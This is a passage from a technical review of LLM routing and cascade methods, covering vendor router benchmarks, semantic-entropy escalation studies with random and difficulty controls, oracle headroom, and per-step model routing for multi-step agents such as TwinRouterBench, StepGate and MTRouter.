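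Not Diamond, a commercial router, ranked 15th. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, OpenRouter uses Not Diamond's technology for its automatic router. The two products' poor results in the two benchmarks may therefore have a common cause and shouldn't count as two independent failures of commercial routing.

### Vendors' own tests

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway between its customers' software and AI model providers. On 30 September 2026 it added a router called Auto Router. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes how the router uses a classifier to rate the complexity of a request and weighs the expected quality of the answer against its cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the classifier also scores the request's ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's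 own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten points below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

These two numbers aren't enough to tell whether Auto Router beats random choice, because the line for random choice also depends on the small model's cost and success rate. Suppose the small model costs 5% as much as Opus 5.5. A random mix that costs a third as much as Opus would send about 30% of requests to Opus and lose about 70% of the gap between the two models. If the small model trails Opus by 20 points, the mix loses 14 and Auto Router does 4 points better than the mix. If the small model trails by 12 points, the mix loses only about 8 and Auto Router does worse than the mix. Auto Router and the mix perform equally when the gap is about 14 points.

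LiteLLM, which makes similar gateway software, has published tests of its router on two sets of questions. On 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, the router cost 40.4% less than sending everything to Claude Opus 5 and kept 97.1% of the quality. On RouterArena's questions, it cost 74.5% less but kept only 87.3% of the quality. Each result is a single point on a trade-off curve, and the difference between them shows how much a router's apparent trade-off depends on the test questions.

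LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares two of the company's routers on three Google Gemini models at about the same cost, a saving of roughly 58%. With the router that analyzes the meaning of a request, the models answered 82 of 90 exact-answer questions correctly, compared with 71 for the router that applies fixed rules for complexity. Only the first router did significantly better than a control that shuffled the routing choices at the same cost.

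## Testing whether the router's choices earned the gain

A router can raise the success rate by sending the right requests to the large model, or just by sending it many requests. LiteLLM's shuffled control distinguishes these cases by comparing the router with random choices at the same cost. Pishehvar and colleagues added further controls in their October 2026 study of semantic entropy, which measures how much a small model's sampled answers differ in meaning. This signal scored about equally well on two benchmarks, but the controls confirmed the result on one and cast doubt on it on the other.

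### What the signal is supposed to predict

Every AUROC refers to a yes-or-no outcome that the signal should predict, called the target. Pishehvar and colleagues test the same signal against three targets:

- Escalation fixes the answer, because the small model is wrong and the large model is right.
- The small model is wrong, whatever the large model does.
- The large model is wrong, whatever the small model does. (Predicting that it is right is the same test in reverse.)

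A signal's score depends a lot on what it is used to predict. On a set of arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.830 for predicting the small model's errors but only 0.613 for predicting which problems escalating to the large model would fix.

The gap comes largely from questions that both models get wrong. The small model is as unsure about those as about questions the large model could answer, so a router that relies on uncertainty sends both kinds to the large model. The invented example below has 100 questions of each kind.

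| Kind of question | Small model right | Large model right | Correct answers gained by escalating all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Medium | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Hard | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Suppose a signal ranks every hard question as more doubtful than every medium one, and every medium one as more doubtful than every easy one. Its AUROC for predicting the small model's errors is high, at 0.90, but an operator limited to 100 large-model calls would use them all on hard questions and gain 3 correct answers. Choosing 100 questions at random would gain about 17, and choosing 100 medium ones would gain 45.

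Pishehvar and colleagues consider it unfair to judge a signal that comes from the small model alone by how well it predicts whether escalation will fix the answer. They consider it fair to judge the signal by how well it predicts whether the small model is wrong. That makes sense for comparing uncertainty measures, but an operator pays for escalation to get fixes, and the example shows that a signal can predict the small model's errors very well while routing worse than chance.

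### Random escalation and the oracle

The study's positive result comes from 250 GSM8K problems, using the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. The 1B model alone solved 37.2% of them and the 12B model alone solved 48.4%. At its best threshold, the router sent 56% of the problems to the 12B model, and the two models together solved 52.8% of all the problems. Sending the same share at random would have solved 43.5%.

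The published rates imply these counts:

| Outcome | Problems | Escalated by the router |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large model is right | 50 | 45 |
| Only the small model is right | 22 | 6 |
| Both are right | 71 | 13 |
| Both are wrong | 107 | 77 |
| Total | 250 | 141 |

Escalating 141 problems at random would have fixed about 28 answers and broken about 12, leaving roughly 109 correct. The router fixed 45 and broke 6, leaving 132 correct. That is about 23 more than random escalation, mostly because the router escalated more of the problems the large model could fix.

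Pishehvar and colleagues describe this baseline as random escalation at matched cost, but it matches only the number of large-model calls. The entropy router also samples ten answers to each problem, an inference cost that random routing avoids.

An oracle router would escalate only the 50 fixable problems and solve 143 of the 250, or 57.2%. Pishehvar and colleagues call its 8.8-point lead over the large model alone the oracle headroom. This lead equals the share of problems that only the small model gets right (22 of 250), which a router can keep by not escalating them. The real router kept 16 of those 22 and missed 5 fixable problems, so it beat the large model by 11 problems. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the router's threshold was the best of several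 tested on the same 250 problems.

On the arithmetic benchmark the headroom was only 2.1 points, or 2 problems out of 96. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend measuring headroom before running a full experiment, because no routing signal can raise accuracy above the large model's by more than that. But a good router could still have avoided most of the large-model calls, since the oracle would have needed the large model for only about 30% of the problems.

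An oracle can also set an unrealistic standard. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (August 2026) points out that an oracle gap shows that the models get different questions right, but not that any rule could pick the right model before it answers. Random variation in the answers widens the gap further, as Chen explains in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026). If two models each solve a question half the time, independently of each other, an oracle that looks at one answer from each scores 75%, but a router that must pick a model before seeing an answer can't do better than 50%. Using 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 open models, Chen estimated that this effect adds 0.4 points to the oracle's score on GSM8K, 3.5 on a set of harder math problems and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. When Pishehvar and colleagues reran GSM8K with fresh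 samples, the oracle's headroom rose from 8.8 to 11.2 points.

### A free rule for difficulty

A signal can predict errors just because it tracks how hard a question looks. To test for this, Pishehvar and colleagues evaluated a simple difficulty measure the same way they evaluated semantic entropy. Their arithmetic problems get harder with longer numbers and more operations, so they defined difficulty as the digit count times the number of operations. A short text-matching rule can read both from the question without running a model.

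GSM8K has no such label, so they counted the calculation lines in each problem's reference solution. A deployed router couldn't use this count because it wouldn't have the solution. That makes the count a harder baseline to beat for semantic entropy, which uses only the small model's own answers.

To see what the AUROCs mean for routing, it helps to convert them into accuracy. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for a cascade's average gain over random escalation across all escalation rates. For two models it is

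average gain = p(1 − p)(A − 0.5) − q(1 − q)(B − 0.5)

where p and q are the success rates of the small and large models, A is the signal's AUROC for predicting the small model's errors, and B is its AUROC for predicting the large model's errors. A high B reduces the gain, because the signal is then spending calls on problems that the large model fails too. For semantic entropy on GSM8K, the formula gives 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, or 5.2 points. The average of the published GSM8K curve is about the same.

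The table applies the formula to both benchmarks. Pishehvar and colleagues ran the 96 arithmetic problems twice.

| Benchmark | Signal | AUROC, small model wrong | AUROC, large model wrong | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, run 1 | Semantic entropy | 0.830 | 0.722 | 2.8 points |
| Arithmetic, run 1 | Difficulty rule | 0.839 | 0.791 | 1.5 points |
| Arithmetic, run 2 | Semantic entropy | 0.867 | 0.714 | 3.7 points |
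| Arithmetic, run 2 | Difficulty rule | 0.830 | 0.791 | 1.1 points |
| GSM8K | Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.639 | 5.2 points |
| GSM8K | Difficulty measure | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.2 points |

Pishehvar and colleagues withdrew their result on the arithmetic problems because the free rule ties semantic entropy there, even though entropy seems to predict the small model's errors about as well on those problems as on GSM8K. On GSM8K, entropy beats difficulty by 0.22, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.820 to 0.915 for entropy, 0.584 to 0.712 for difficulty) don't overlap. A version of the difficulty measure that uses the recorded outcomes of similarly hard problems did worse, at 0.558.

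The last column makes the conclusion for arithmetic a little less clear. The difficulty rule predicts the large model's errors better than entropy does, which makes it a worse router. But entropy's advantage is only one to three correct answers out of 96, which is too few to be sure of or to justify ten samples per problem.

Pishehvar and colleagues also used the difficulty check to predict correctly where their lookup method would fail. The method judges a new question by the recorded outcomes of similar past ones, and on arithmetic it predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. Similar past problems also predicted a problem's difficulty almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, so the method was probably just looking up difficulty. The researchers therefore expected it to fail on GSM8K, where the wording doesn't reveal how many steps a solution needs. There the correlation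 was 0.23 and the AUROC fell to 0.518.

Research outside routing supports the same control. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examined claims that a model's internal state reveals early on whether its reasoning will succeed. Across 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty measure that ignored the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range reported for methods that read the internal state. Bulut also rebuilt one of those methods. After four tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.849 across different problems, but only 0.496, about chance, when separating successful from failed attempts at the same problem.

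When a router chooses among many models, the equivalent simple rule is to use one model for each type of task. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions and found 29 that the best single model got wrong and another model got right. Using a fixed model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29. Lee chose the model for each type using the same questions, so the rule would probably do worse on new ones.

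### Escalations that don't help

Pishehvar and colleagues track two kinds of bad escalation. A harmful escalation replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A wasted escalation is any escalation of a problem that the small model had already solved, including the harmful ones. At the best GSM8K threshold, 4.3% of escalations were harmful (6 of 141) and 13.5% were wasted (19 of 141). When the router escalated 89% of problems, the shares rose to 8.5% and 30%, because it was also escalating problems on which the small model's confidence was fairly high. Measuring either share requires graded answers from both models, which an operator can get in a test but not on live requests.

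Neither measure counts the 77 escalated problems that both models got wrong. They made up 55% of the router's large-model calls, and the operator pays as much for each of them as for a call that corrects the small model's answer.

PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, is an extreme case. In a trial run, the large model answered 28% correctly, including all of the 12% that the small model got right. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that neither model had the knowledge and that the questions called for looking up documents, so they dropped PopQA. Yet their figures imply that escalation would have fixed 16% of the answers, not much less than the 20% on GSM8K. A router could have saved money on PopQA, but a signal based on the small model's uncertainty would have trouble telling that 16% from the 72% that both models got wrong.

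A grading bug also lowered both models' scores in the trial. The code kept only the last sentence of each answer and searched it for the correct fact. One answer identified George Rankin as a politician in its first sentence, so the grader marked it wrong. Fixing the bug more than doubled both scores.

Even when a signal finds errors well, escalation can fail to help because the second model also makes correct answers wrong. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that judge how a news article portrays a given person or organization. On a Slovenian dataset, 42% of the classifier's 216 least confident predictions were wrong, against 20% overall. A second classifier corrected 24 of those 216 predictions but made 59 correct ones wrong. Gemma 3 27B, asked to reconsider the first classifier's answers, corrected 11 and made 9 wrong. The second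 classifier was weaker overall on this dataset, whereas escalation ordinarily goes to a better model. On English political news, averaging the two classifiers' predictions helped.

### Noise and a vanishing pilot result

Pishehvar and colleagues' first arithmetic test had 15 problems. Semantic entropy scored 0.929 for predicting the small model's errors, and 1.000 when combined with token probabilities. It scored 0.620 for predicting which answers escalation would fix, which looked weak but promising. With 100 problems, no signal scored above 0.53 for predicting fixes, and the router did no better than random escalation.

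Chance can easily produce a result like the pilot's. If 5 of the 15 problems were fixable, a useless signal would score 0.62 or more about a quarter of the time. The score for token probabilities alone was even less stable, falling from 0.857 for predicting the small model's errors in the pilot to about 0.43, worse than guessing, on the 96-problem set.

The same caution applies to a more complex signal they built later, a classifier trained on the small model's internal state. It raised the AUROC for predicting fixes from 0.733 to 0.895, but the test set had only 26 problems, and they seem to have used scores on those same problems to decide which changes to keep.

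The results also change when only the random sampling differs. Between the two runs of the 96 arithmetic problems, the large model's results were identical and the small model's changed on two problems, yet entropy's AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.867. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore ignore any AUROC difference below about 0.04.

That figure comes from one pair of runs and is probably too low. In a rerun of GSM8K, the AUROC for predicting fixes fell from 0.734 to 0.682, and the AUROC for predicting the large model's errors rose from 0.639 to 0.684. Both changes are larger than 0.04. The AUROC for the small model's errors changed little, from 0.871 to 0.862, and it was 0.863 on a separate sample of 150 problems. On that sample, entropy's AUROC for predicting fixes was 0.648, and its confidence interval overlapped the difficulty measure's. The finding that entropy detects the small model's mistakes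 on GSM8K is therefore solid, but its advantage in finding fixable problems is less certain.

Noise affects larger models as well. Lee ran all 14 models on the 294 questions twice, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and 5.4% of the grades changed. Claude Opus 5 got 249 questions right in one run and 252 in the other. If a router beats the best single model by three questions on a test of this size, the difference may be noise.

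### How far the GSM8K result reaches

The positive result comes from one dataset and one pair of small models. Gemma 3 12B solved less than half of a set of grade-school math problems, and the models that companies now sell are far stronger. The setup may explain part of its weakness. Pishehvar and colleagues raised the cap on answers from 128 to 256 tokens to leave room for step-by-step reasoning, but some solutions may still have been cut off before the final number. That would inflate the number of problems that both models fail. An earlier prompt that asked for only the final number had hidden most of the large model's advantage on the arithmetic problems.

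The cost ratio of 12, which comes from parameter counts, doesn't affect the accuracy results, but it determines whether the router is worth using. At the August 2026 prices that Lee lists, GPT-5.6 Sol costs 25 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna, which would be just enough to offset the cost of ten samples at the router's best threshold. Claude Fable 5 costs only five times as much as Claude Sonnet 5, which would not be enough.

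*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) found that semantic entropy did not work at all for the same small model, Gemma 3 1B, on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The model kept giving the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy was close to zero and the router never escalated. Math problems leave room for different mistakes, so repeated attempts are more likely to disagree.

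Mudgal reports gains of up to 50 points with other pairs of models, but compares the routers only with the small model. In one test, the router sent 80% of the questions to the larger model and accuracy rose from 20% to 65%. Sending a random 80% would also have captured about 80% of the gap between the two models. Without a comparison with random routing, it isn't clear how much the signal contributed. Most of these tests had only 20 to 50 questions per dataset.

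### The same controls on other tasks

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, independently used several of the same controls on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They tested pairs of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones had 3 to 4 billion. The routing signal was the gap in probability between the small model's top two answers. They compared routing on this gap with random escalation, averaged over 100 random draws, and with an oracle.

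| Benchmark | Both models wrong | Average AUROC for predicting fixes | Gain over random at 50% escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 11–12% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 21–28% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 64–67% | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

The signal beat random escalation for all three model pairs on the first two benchmarks, but for only one pair on the third, where both models usually failed. The small models were also overconfident on the third benchmark. Even among the fifth of answers they were most confident about, 63% to 86% were wrong.

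An oracle that escalated half of the knowledge and reasoning questions would have scored 33% to 36%, compared with 20% to 25% for the router. Hossen and colleagues take this as evidence that a large gain was available and that the router's signal did not capture it. Some of that gain is probably out of reach, because the large models scored only 24% to 29% on these questions. Some of their extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which no signal could predict.

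Hossen and colleagues didn't test a rule that estimates difficulty from the question alone, so a simple measure such as question length might have matched some of the gains on the other two benchmarks. Escalating 25% of the inputs took 28% to 58% less time than running the large model on every input, but escalating 50% took only 1% to 32% less. They suggest that the signal sometimes selects unusually long inputs, in which case random escalation at the same rate would have taken less time.

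## Agents that take many steps

The controls in the previous section apply to separate questions, but an agent's steps depend on one another. If a small model edits the wrong file at step 3 of a coding task, the edit stays in the project and in every later prompt. A large model that takes over at step 4 has to find and undo the mistake before it can make progress.

This dependence makes it hard to find out which steps the small model could have handled. Comparing n models on a single question takes n runs. Comparing every way to assign those models to the steps of an m-step task takes n^m runs, because the choice at one step changes the prompt at the next. With four models and nine steps, that is 262,144 runs for one task. Researchers therefore test a few of the combinations or estimate the rest from stored runs.

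### Continuing another model's work

Even a capable model can do badly when it continues from another model's history. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Handoff Tax* with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a fix works. One model worked up to a step fixed in advance, and another finished the task. The table gives success rates and costs per task when the small model started, averaged over seven handover points. It includes only tasks that were still running at the handover.

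| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.7% at $0.40 | 58.7% at $0.06 |
| Large model only | 79.2% at $0.72 | 83.7% at $0.47 |
| Large model takes over with the full history | 69.2% at $1.61 | 67.5% at $0.36 |
| Large model takes over with the file edits but no history | 72.4% at $0.81 | 79.7% at $0.50 |
| Large model starts again from scratch | 79.2% at $0.90 | 83.7% at $0.51 |

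When Opus continued from Haiku's full history, it solved fewer tasks than it did alone and cost more than twice as much. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again solved more tasks and cost less. With the GPT pair, escalation cost less than using Sol throughout, but assigning whole tasks to Luna or Sol at random would have solved about 77% of them for the same $0.36, almost ten percentage points more than escalation did.

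These results are poor partly because the large model took over at a fixed step, whether or not the small one was struggling. A router that could reliably detect when the small model was struggling would leave the other runs alone. A history containing steps from both models isn't always harmful. ReDAct, which brings in the large model for one step at a time, solved slightly more household tasks than its large model did alone.

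Switching from the large model to the small one partway through a task worked better than the reverse. When Opus started and Haiku finished with the full history, the pair solved 65.6% of tasks for $0.51, about six points above a random mix of the two models at that cost. The GPT pair solved 81.0% for $0.41, slightly below its random mix. In both pairs, the small model did worse if it didn't receive the large model's history. When the small model went first, the large model had done better without the earlier history.

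The effect of switching models also depends on the type of task. In conversations where the user reveals requirements gradually, switching to the large Claude model recovered 86% of the quality gap on average, probably because the whole problem was visible only at the end. In ordinary conversation, *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that a single turn by a different model measurably changed performance. Switching between models in the GPT-5 family made almost no difference.

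### Lowering one step at a time

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, avoid the n^m problem by changing one step at a time and running the task again. They sort eleven models into four price tiers, from DeepSeek V3.2 and similar models at the bottom to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top. The search starts from a run in which a top-tier model solved the task. Then, for each step in order:

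1. Opus guesses whether a cheaper tier could handle the step and where to start looking.
2. The system reruns the task with a cheaper model at that step, the tiers already chosen for earlier steps, and the top tier for all later ones.
3. If the task still succeeds in no more steps than before, the cheaper tier becomes the step's label. If not, the system tries the next tier up.

A nine-step task then needs at most 27 tests of a tier instead of 262,144 runs. Each test can take several runs, because a tier passes if any of its models succeeds. In one check, trying three models per tier found a cheaper tier for 28 of 33 steps, while trying a single model did so for only 15.

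The resulting dataset has 970 labeled steps from 520 tasks, covering coding, tool use, questions about documents, meeting summaries and general office work. The cheapest tier was enough for 689 of the steps. The top tier was necessary for 170, and 168 of those were in coding tasks, where half of all steps needed it. Only two steps outside coding needed the top tier, so a benchmark without coding tasks would have made routing look very easy.

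Some labels may be too high, because when Opus guesses that a step can't go to a cheaper tier, the search skips it and the top-tier label rests on that guess. Human reviewers checked 64 steps and found one whose label was too high. Labels can also be too low, because one lucky run is enough to pass. Yang and colleagues reran five labeled steps three times each, and in four of them one of the three runs failed. If three models in a tier each succeed two times out of three, independently of each other, at least one will pass 96% of the time, but the router has to send the step to just one of them, which will succeed about 67% of the time.

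### No credit for savings on failed tasks

A cheap router can appear to save a lot of money by failing cheaply. Yang and colleagues rule this out in their scoring. If a task succeeds, the router earns the difference between the cost of using the top tier throughout and its own cost. If the task fails, it earns nothing and loses what it spent, on the reasoning that the user must now pay for the top tier as well. The saving is

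(savings on successful tasks − spending on failed tasks) ÷ cost of using the top tier for everything

Suppose ten tasks cost $1.00 each with the top tier and $0.20 each with a router. Comparing only the bills gives a saving of 80%, however many tasks the router fails. If the $0.20 spent on each failed task is instead subtracted from the savings on the successful ones, a router that fails two of the ten saves (8 × 0.80 − 2 × 0.20) ÷ 10 = 60%, and one that fails five saves 30%.

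The method of counting savings changed the ranking of two routers. ClawRouter, which follows fixed rules, usually picked one tier above the label, which kept its cost low, but it picked too weak a model at some point in 38 of the 40 coding tasks. SR-KNN, which looks up the most similar past prompt, did so in 10. The method Yang and colleagues chose put SR-KNN ahead, by 56.2% to 53.8%, but the four others they tried all put ClawRouter ahead. SR-KNN also had an unfair advantage, because it looked up prompts in the same collection on which it was tested.

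### One hundred live coding tasks

Scoring a router against the labels costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show what happens when the router controls a real agent. So Yang and colleagues ran four policies on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, none of which came with labels. Of these, 82 come from the Django web framework and 18 from the astronomy library Astropy, so they aren't a random sample.

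One policy was a simple classifier trained on the 970 labels. It converts the latest request into a list of numbers, adds a few facts such as the number of messages so far, and picks a tier. The others were SR-KNN, a version of the classifier's software that follows fixed rules, and Opus 4.6 at every step. The leaderboard adds $0.60 to the bill for each unsolved task, slightly more than Opus spends on an average task. The last two columns recompute the bill with larger charges for unsolved tasks.

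| Policy | Solved | Inference cost | Bill at $0.60 per failure | Bill at $5 | Bill at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained router | 75 | $25.66 | $40.66 | $150.66 | $1,275.66 |
| SR-KNN | 75 | $55.61 | $70.61 | $180.61 | $1,305.61 |
| Opus 4.6 only | 74 | $54.73 | $70.33 | $184.73 | $1,354.73 |
| Rule-based router | 73 | $172.56 | $188.76 | $307.56 | $1,522.56 |

The trained router cost 53% less than Opus. It was the cheapest policy and no other solved more tasks, so it ranks first whatever cost is assigned to a failure. SR-KNN ranks second if a failure costs more than $0.88, and Opus ranks second if it costs less.

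The trained router's lead is less secure than it looks in the table, because it depends on a difference of one task. If the router had solved 71 tasks to Opus's 74 in a second run, Opus would have been cheaper overall whenever a failure cost more than $9.69, which is less than ten minutes' pay for an engineer earning $60 an hour. A charge of $0.60 per failure is reasonable if another program can fix the failure for that price, but far too low if a person has to diagnose a faulty patch.

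The rule-based router cost three times as much as Opus alone, even though every other model in the pool was cheaper. Frequent switching is a likely cause, because each switch loses the benefit of cached text. In one 13-step example with the labeled tiers, a single switch back to the top tier made up 64% of the run's cost.

The test did not compare the router with a random router or with a cheaper model working alone. Gemini 3 Flash, which was in the pool, costs a tenth as much as Opus per input token. If it could solve nearly as many of these Django and Astropy tasks by itself, the saving would come more from the low prices in the pool than from the router's choices.

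### Deciding before each action

*Do I Need the Cloud?* includes the random control. Its system, StepGate, runs a small model on the user's device and, before each action, estimates the chance that the action is wrong. The estimate draws on the model's token probabilities, whether the proposed command has the right format, how often repeated attempts agree, earlier errors in the task, and how much harm the action could do. StepGate carries out actions with a low chance of error, tries once more locally on doubtful ones, and escalates those most likely to be wrong.

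The small model was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the large one Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards. On 52 single-step tasks, StepGate escalated 30.8% of actions. The comparison below adjusts each competing method to escalate at the same rate. Risky actions are those that affect other people, money or privacy, such as emailing an outsider.

| System | Success rate | Wrong risky actions |
|---|---|---|
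| Small model only | 67.3% | 15.4% |
| One choice per task, from the request alone | 69.2% | 15.4% |
| Random escalation | 74.7% | 11.2% |
| Escalation when repeated attempts disagree | 78.8% | 9.6% |
| StepGate | 82.7% | 3.8% |
| Large model only | 92.3% | 3.8% |

Matching the escalation rates changed the result. At its original setting, the disagreement-based rule escalated 38.5% of actions and tied with StepGate on success.

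StepGate and the large model each took 2 wrong risky actions out of 52, compared with 8 for the small model alone. Removing the risk information while keeping the escalation rate the same left the success rate unchanged and raised the number of wrong risky actions only from 2 to 3, so the test doesn't show that the risk information prevented harmful actions. The test also included no destructive actions, such as permanently deleting files, which operators would worry about most.

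Errors add up over longer tasks. On 100 tasks averaging 4.1 steps, the small model got 70.5% of its actions right but finished only 48% of the tasks, while the large model finished 82%. With 30% of actions escalated, StepGate, which chooses a model at each step, finished 69%, compared with 60% for random escalation and 57% for a router that chose once at the start. The evidence that StepGate beats the one-time router is fairly strong (p = 0.029), but the evidence that it beats random escalation is weaker (p = 0.108).

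### Which steps need the large model

*AgentRouter*, by Paul and Nandy, predicts the cheapest adequate tier for each step from the kind of step, such as planning, retrieving or formatting, and the amount of reasoning and context involved. To train it, Paul and Nandy ran all four tiers on 50,000 steps. They labeled each step assuming that every earlier step had gone to its own cheapest adequate tier, so the labels reflect the histories the router will create, in which different tiers handled different steps.

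On 2,400 test tasks, the router cut costs by 71.8% and kept 97.3% of the quality of using the top model throughout. The 14.2% of steps that needed the top tier accounted for 48.3% of the remaining cost, mostly because the other steps had become so cheap. These top-tier steps cost 13.6% of the original bill (48.3% of the remaining 28.2%), almost exactly their share of all steps. Even if every other step were free, the saving could rise only to about 86%.

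The router's quality would probably be lower in a working service than in the experiments. After each task, the system checks the result and reruns failed steps with the top model if quality is too low. In the experiments, this check used the correct answers, which a working service doesn't have. The check triggered on fewer than 4% of tasks, so it could have added a few points at most, but that is significant when the reported quality loss was only 2.7 points. The method also assumes that the steps are known or predictable before the agent starts, which suits document processing better than debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last one.

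In *MTRouter*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a router to predict how the whole task will end if a given model takes the next turn. They trained it on 29,693 recorded runs, which cost about $1,620 to collect. Some runs used one model throughout, and others picked a model at random at every turn. Leaving out the random runs lowered the router's score on ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, from 53.8 to 47.2. Single-model runs don't fully prepare the router, because in use it will face histories that mix models.

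In live runs on ScienceWorld, MTRouter scored 53.8 for $5.70, while GPT-5 scored 48.4 for $13.90. In successful runs, MTRouter switched models about 5 times, compared with about 20 for Router-R1, an earlier router that uses a language model to choose at every turn. After an error, MTRouter kept the same model 90% of the time, compared with 38% for Router-R1, and its next turn was more often free of errors.

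This is evidence against switching to another model after every mistake. An agent that types an invalid command can often correct it on the next turn without help. The comparison doesn't prove that switching less caused the better results, because the two routers also chose different models and the count of switches covers only successful runs. MTRouter's costs leave out cached prices. Including them would probably widen its cost gap with Router-R1 and narrow its cost gap with GPT-5, which never switches.

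### Choosing by type of call

Some agents make only a few kinds of model call, and the kind is known before each call. Their developers can test each kind once and assign it a fixed model, without a router. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* for Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system that makes five kinds of call. These calls sort the user's requests, classify requests about the home system, turn commands into device actions, plan automations, and write code for the automations.

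One study tested seven local models and two hosted ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 280 cases. The best all-round local model was statistically indistinguishable from either hosted model on four of the five kinds of call, all except code writing. One of those four, device actions, accounted for 81% of the money spent on Sonnet, because each prompt contains the full list of devices in the building, about 28,000 tokens. Most of the Sonnet spending therefore went to calls that a local model could handle.

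In a live home, Kasnesis and colleagues compared using Sonnet for everything with using it only for planning and code. A person judged whether each request had the right effect and no others.

| Setup | Successful requests | Hosted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet for every call | 40 of 46 | $2.47 |
| Sonnet for planning and code only | 39 of 46 | $0.70 |
| Local models for every call | 36 of 46 | $0 |

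Hosted spending fell by 72%. The spending figures exclude the cost of the local computer, a high-end machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The top two rows differ by one request, but both come to 39 of 43 if three requests that ran into faults elsewhere in the software are left out. The judge also knew which setup was running.

Average accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing a local model to control the devices. Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B scored 56% and 51% overall on device actions, but they made different errors. When asked to operate devices the building didn't have, Gemma 4 E2B operated something else 87% of the time. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing on 73% of the requests it should have carried out. Anyone choosing a model to control door locks needs to know both error rates, because an unwanted action and a missed one have very different consequences.

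A fixed assignment costs nothing to run and can't send an easy request to the wrong kind of model, but it can't adjust when a normally easy call turns out to be hard. Kasnesis and colleagues didn't compare it with a trained router. An operator could use both by letting a router choose among models within one kind of call.

### When stored outputs mislead

Looking up stored answers is enough to score a router on separate questions. The same shortcut for an agent, called replay, puts another model's stored output into a recorded run and assumes that the later steps would have been the same. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested that assumption on SWE-bench Verified with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Gonuguntla rebuilt the files as they stood 30% or 70% of the way through recorded runs. One copy then continued with the other model, while a control copy continued with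 the same model to measure how much runs vary without a switch.

After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. In the controls, it differed in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after an early switch still matched what happened, compared with 34% to 39% after a late one. Replaying the recorded steps would therefore have tested most of the router's later choices in situations that did not occur.

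Two agents can take different actions and reach the same result, such as fixing the same bug in different ways. Gonuguntla's evidence on results is thin because the models solved at most 3% of tasks when working alone. Replay predicted failure for all three switched runs that succeeded and success for two that failed, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate. But five cases are too few to show how often replay's predictions would be wrong for a router built on competent models.

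The two halves of TwinRouterBench offer a check with stronger models. Scoring against stored labels counts a coding task as failed if the router picks too cheap a tier at even one step. Under this scoring, the rule-based router failed 39 of 40 coding tasks, but in the live test it solved 73 of 100. The live tasks were different and may have been easier, but a gap this large suggests that agents often recover from a step that went to too weak a model. The stored labels also gave a wrong estimate of that router's cost, a saving of 16% over using the top tier throughout. They correctly showed that it saved much less than SR-KNN, so they can still help a developer discard bad designs early.

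Replay is safest when a call's output doesn't feed into later calls. In the home-automation study, the stored tests predicted that moving device commands to a local model would lose about four points, and the live system lost one command in 26. Automations that keep running were more of a problem. Some generated programs read zero forever because a framework function always returned an empty list, and a test that only checked whether the code was well formed would have passed them. The live system also answered several requests from a catalogue of ready-made automations, so those requests never reached the code-writing model.

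Reweighting stored runs is a possible compromise. A researcher records runs in which a coin flip picks the model at each step, then counts only those whose flips match the choices of the router under test. But with two models and 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches at every step, which is the n^m problem again. More refined methods keep partial matches, but Gonuguntla warns that they also become unreliable over long runs. Restarting from a saved point, as in the Replay Gap experiment, avoids rerunning the early steps and gives an actual result for each switch it tests.

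Full live tests may cost less than researchers expect. Running the four policies in the TwinRouterBench comparison on their 100 tasks cost $308.56 in total, and the rule-based router accounted for more than half of that.

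## What it takes to show that the small model can stand in

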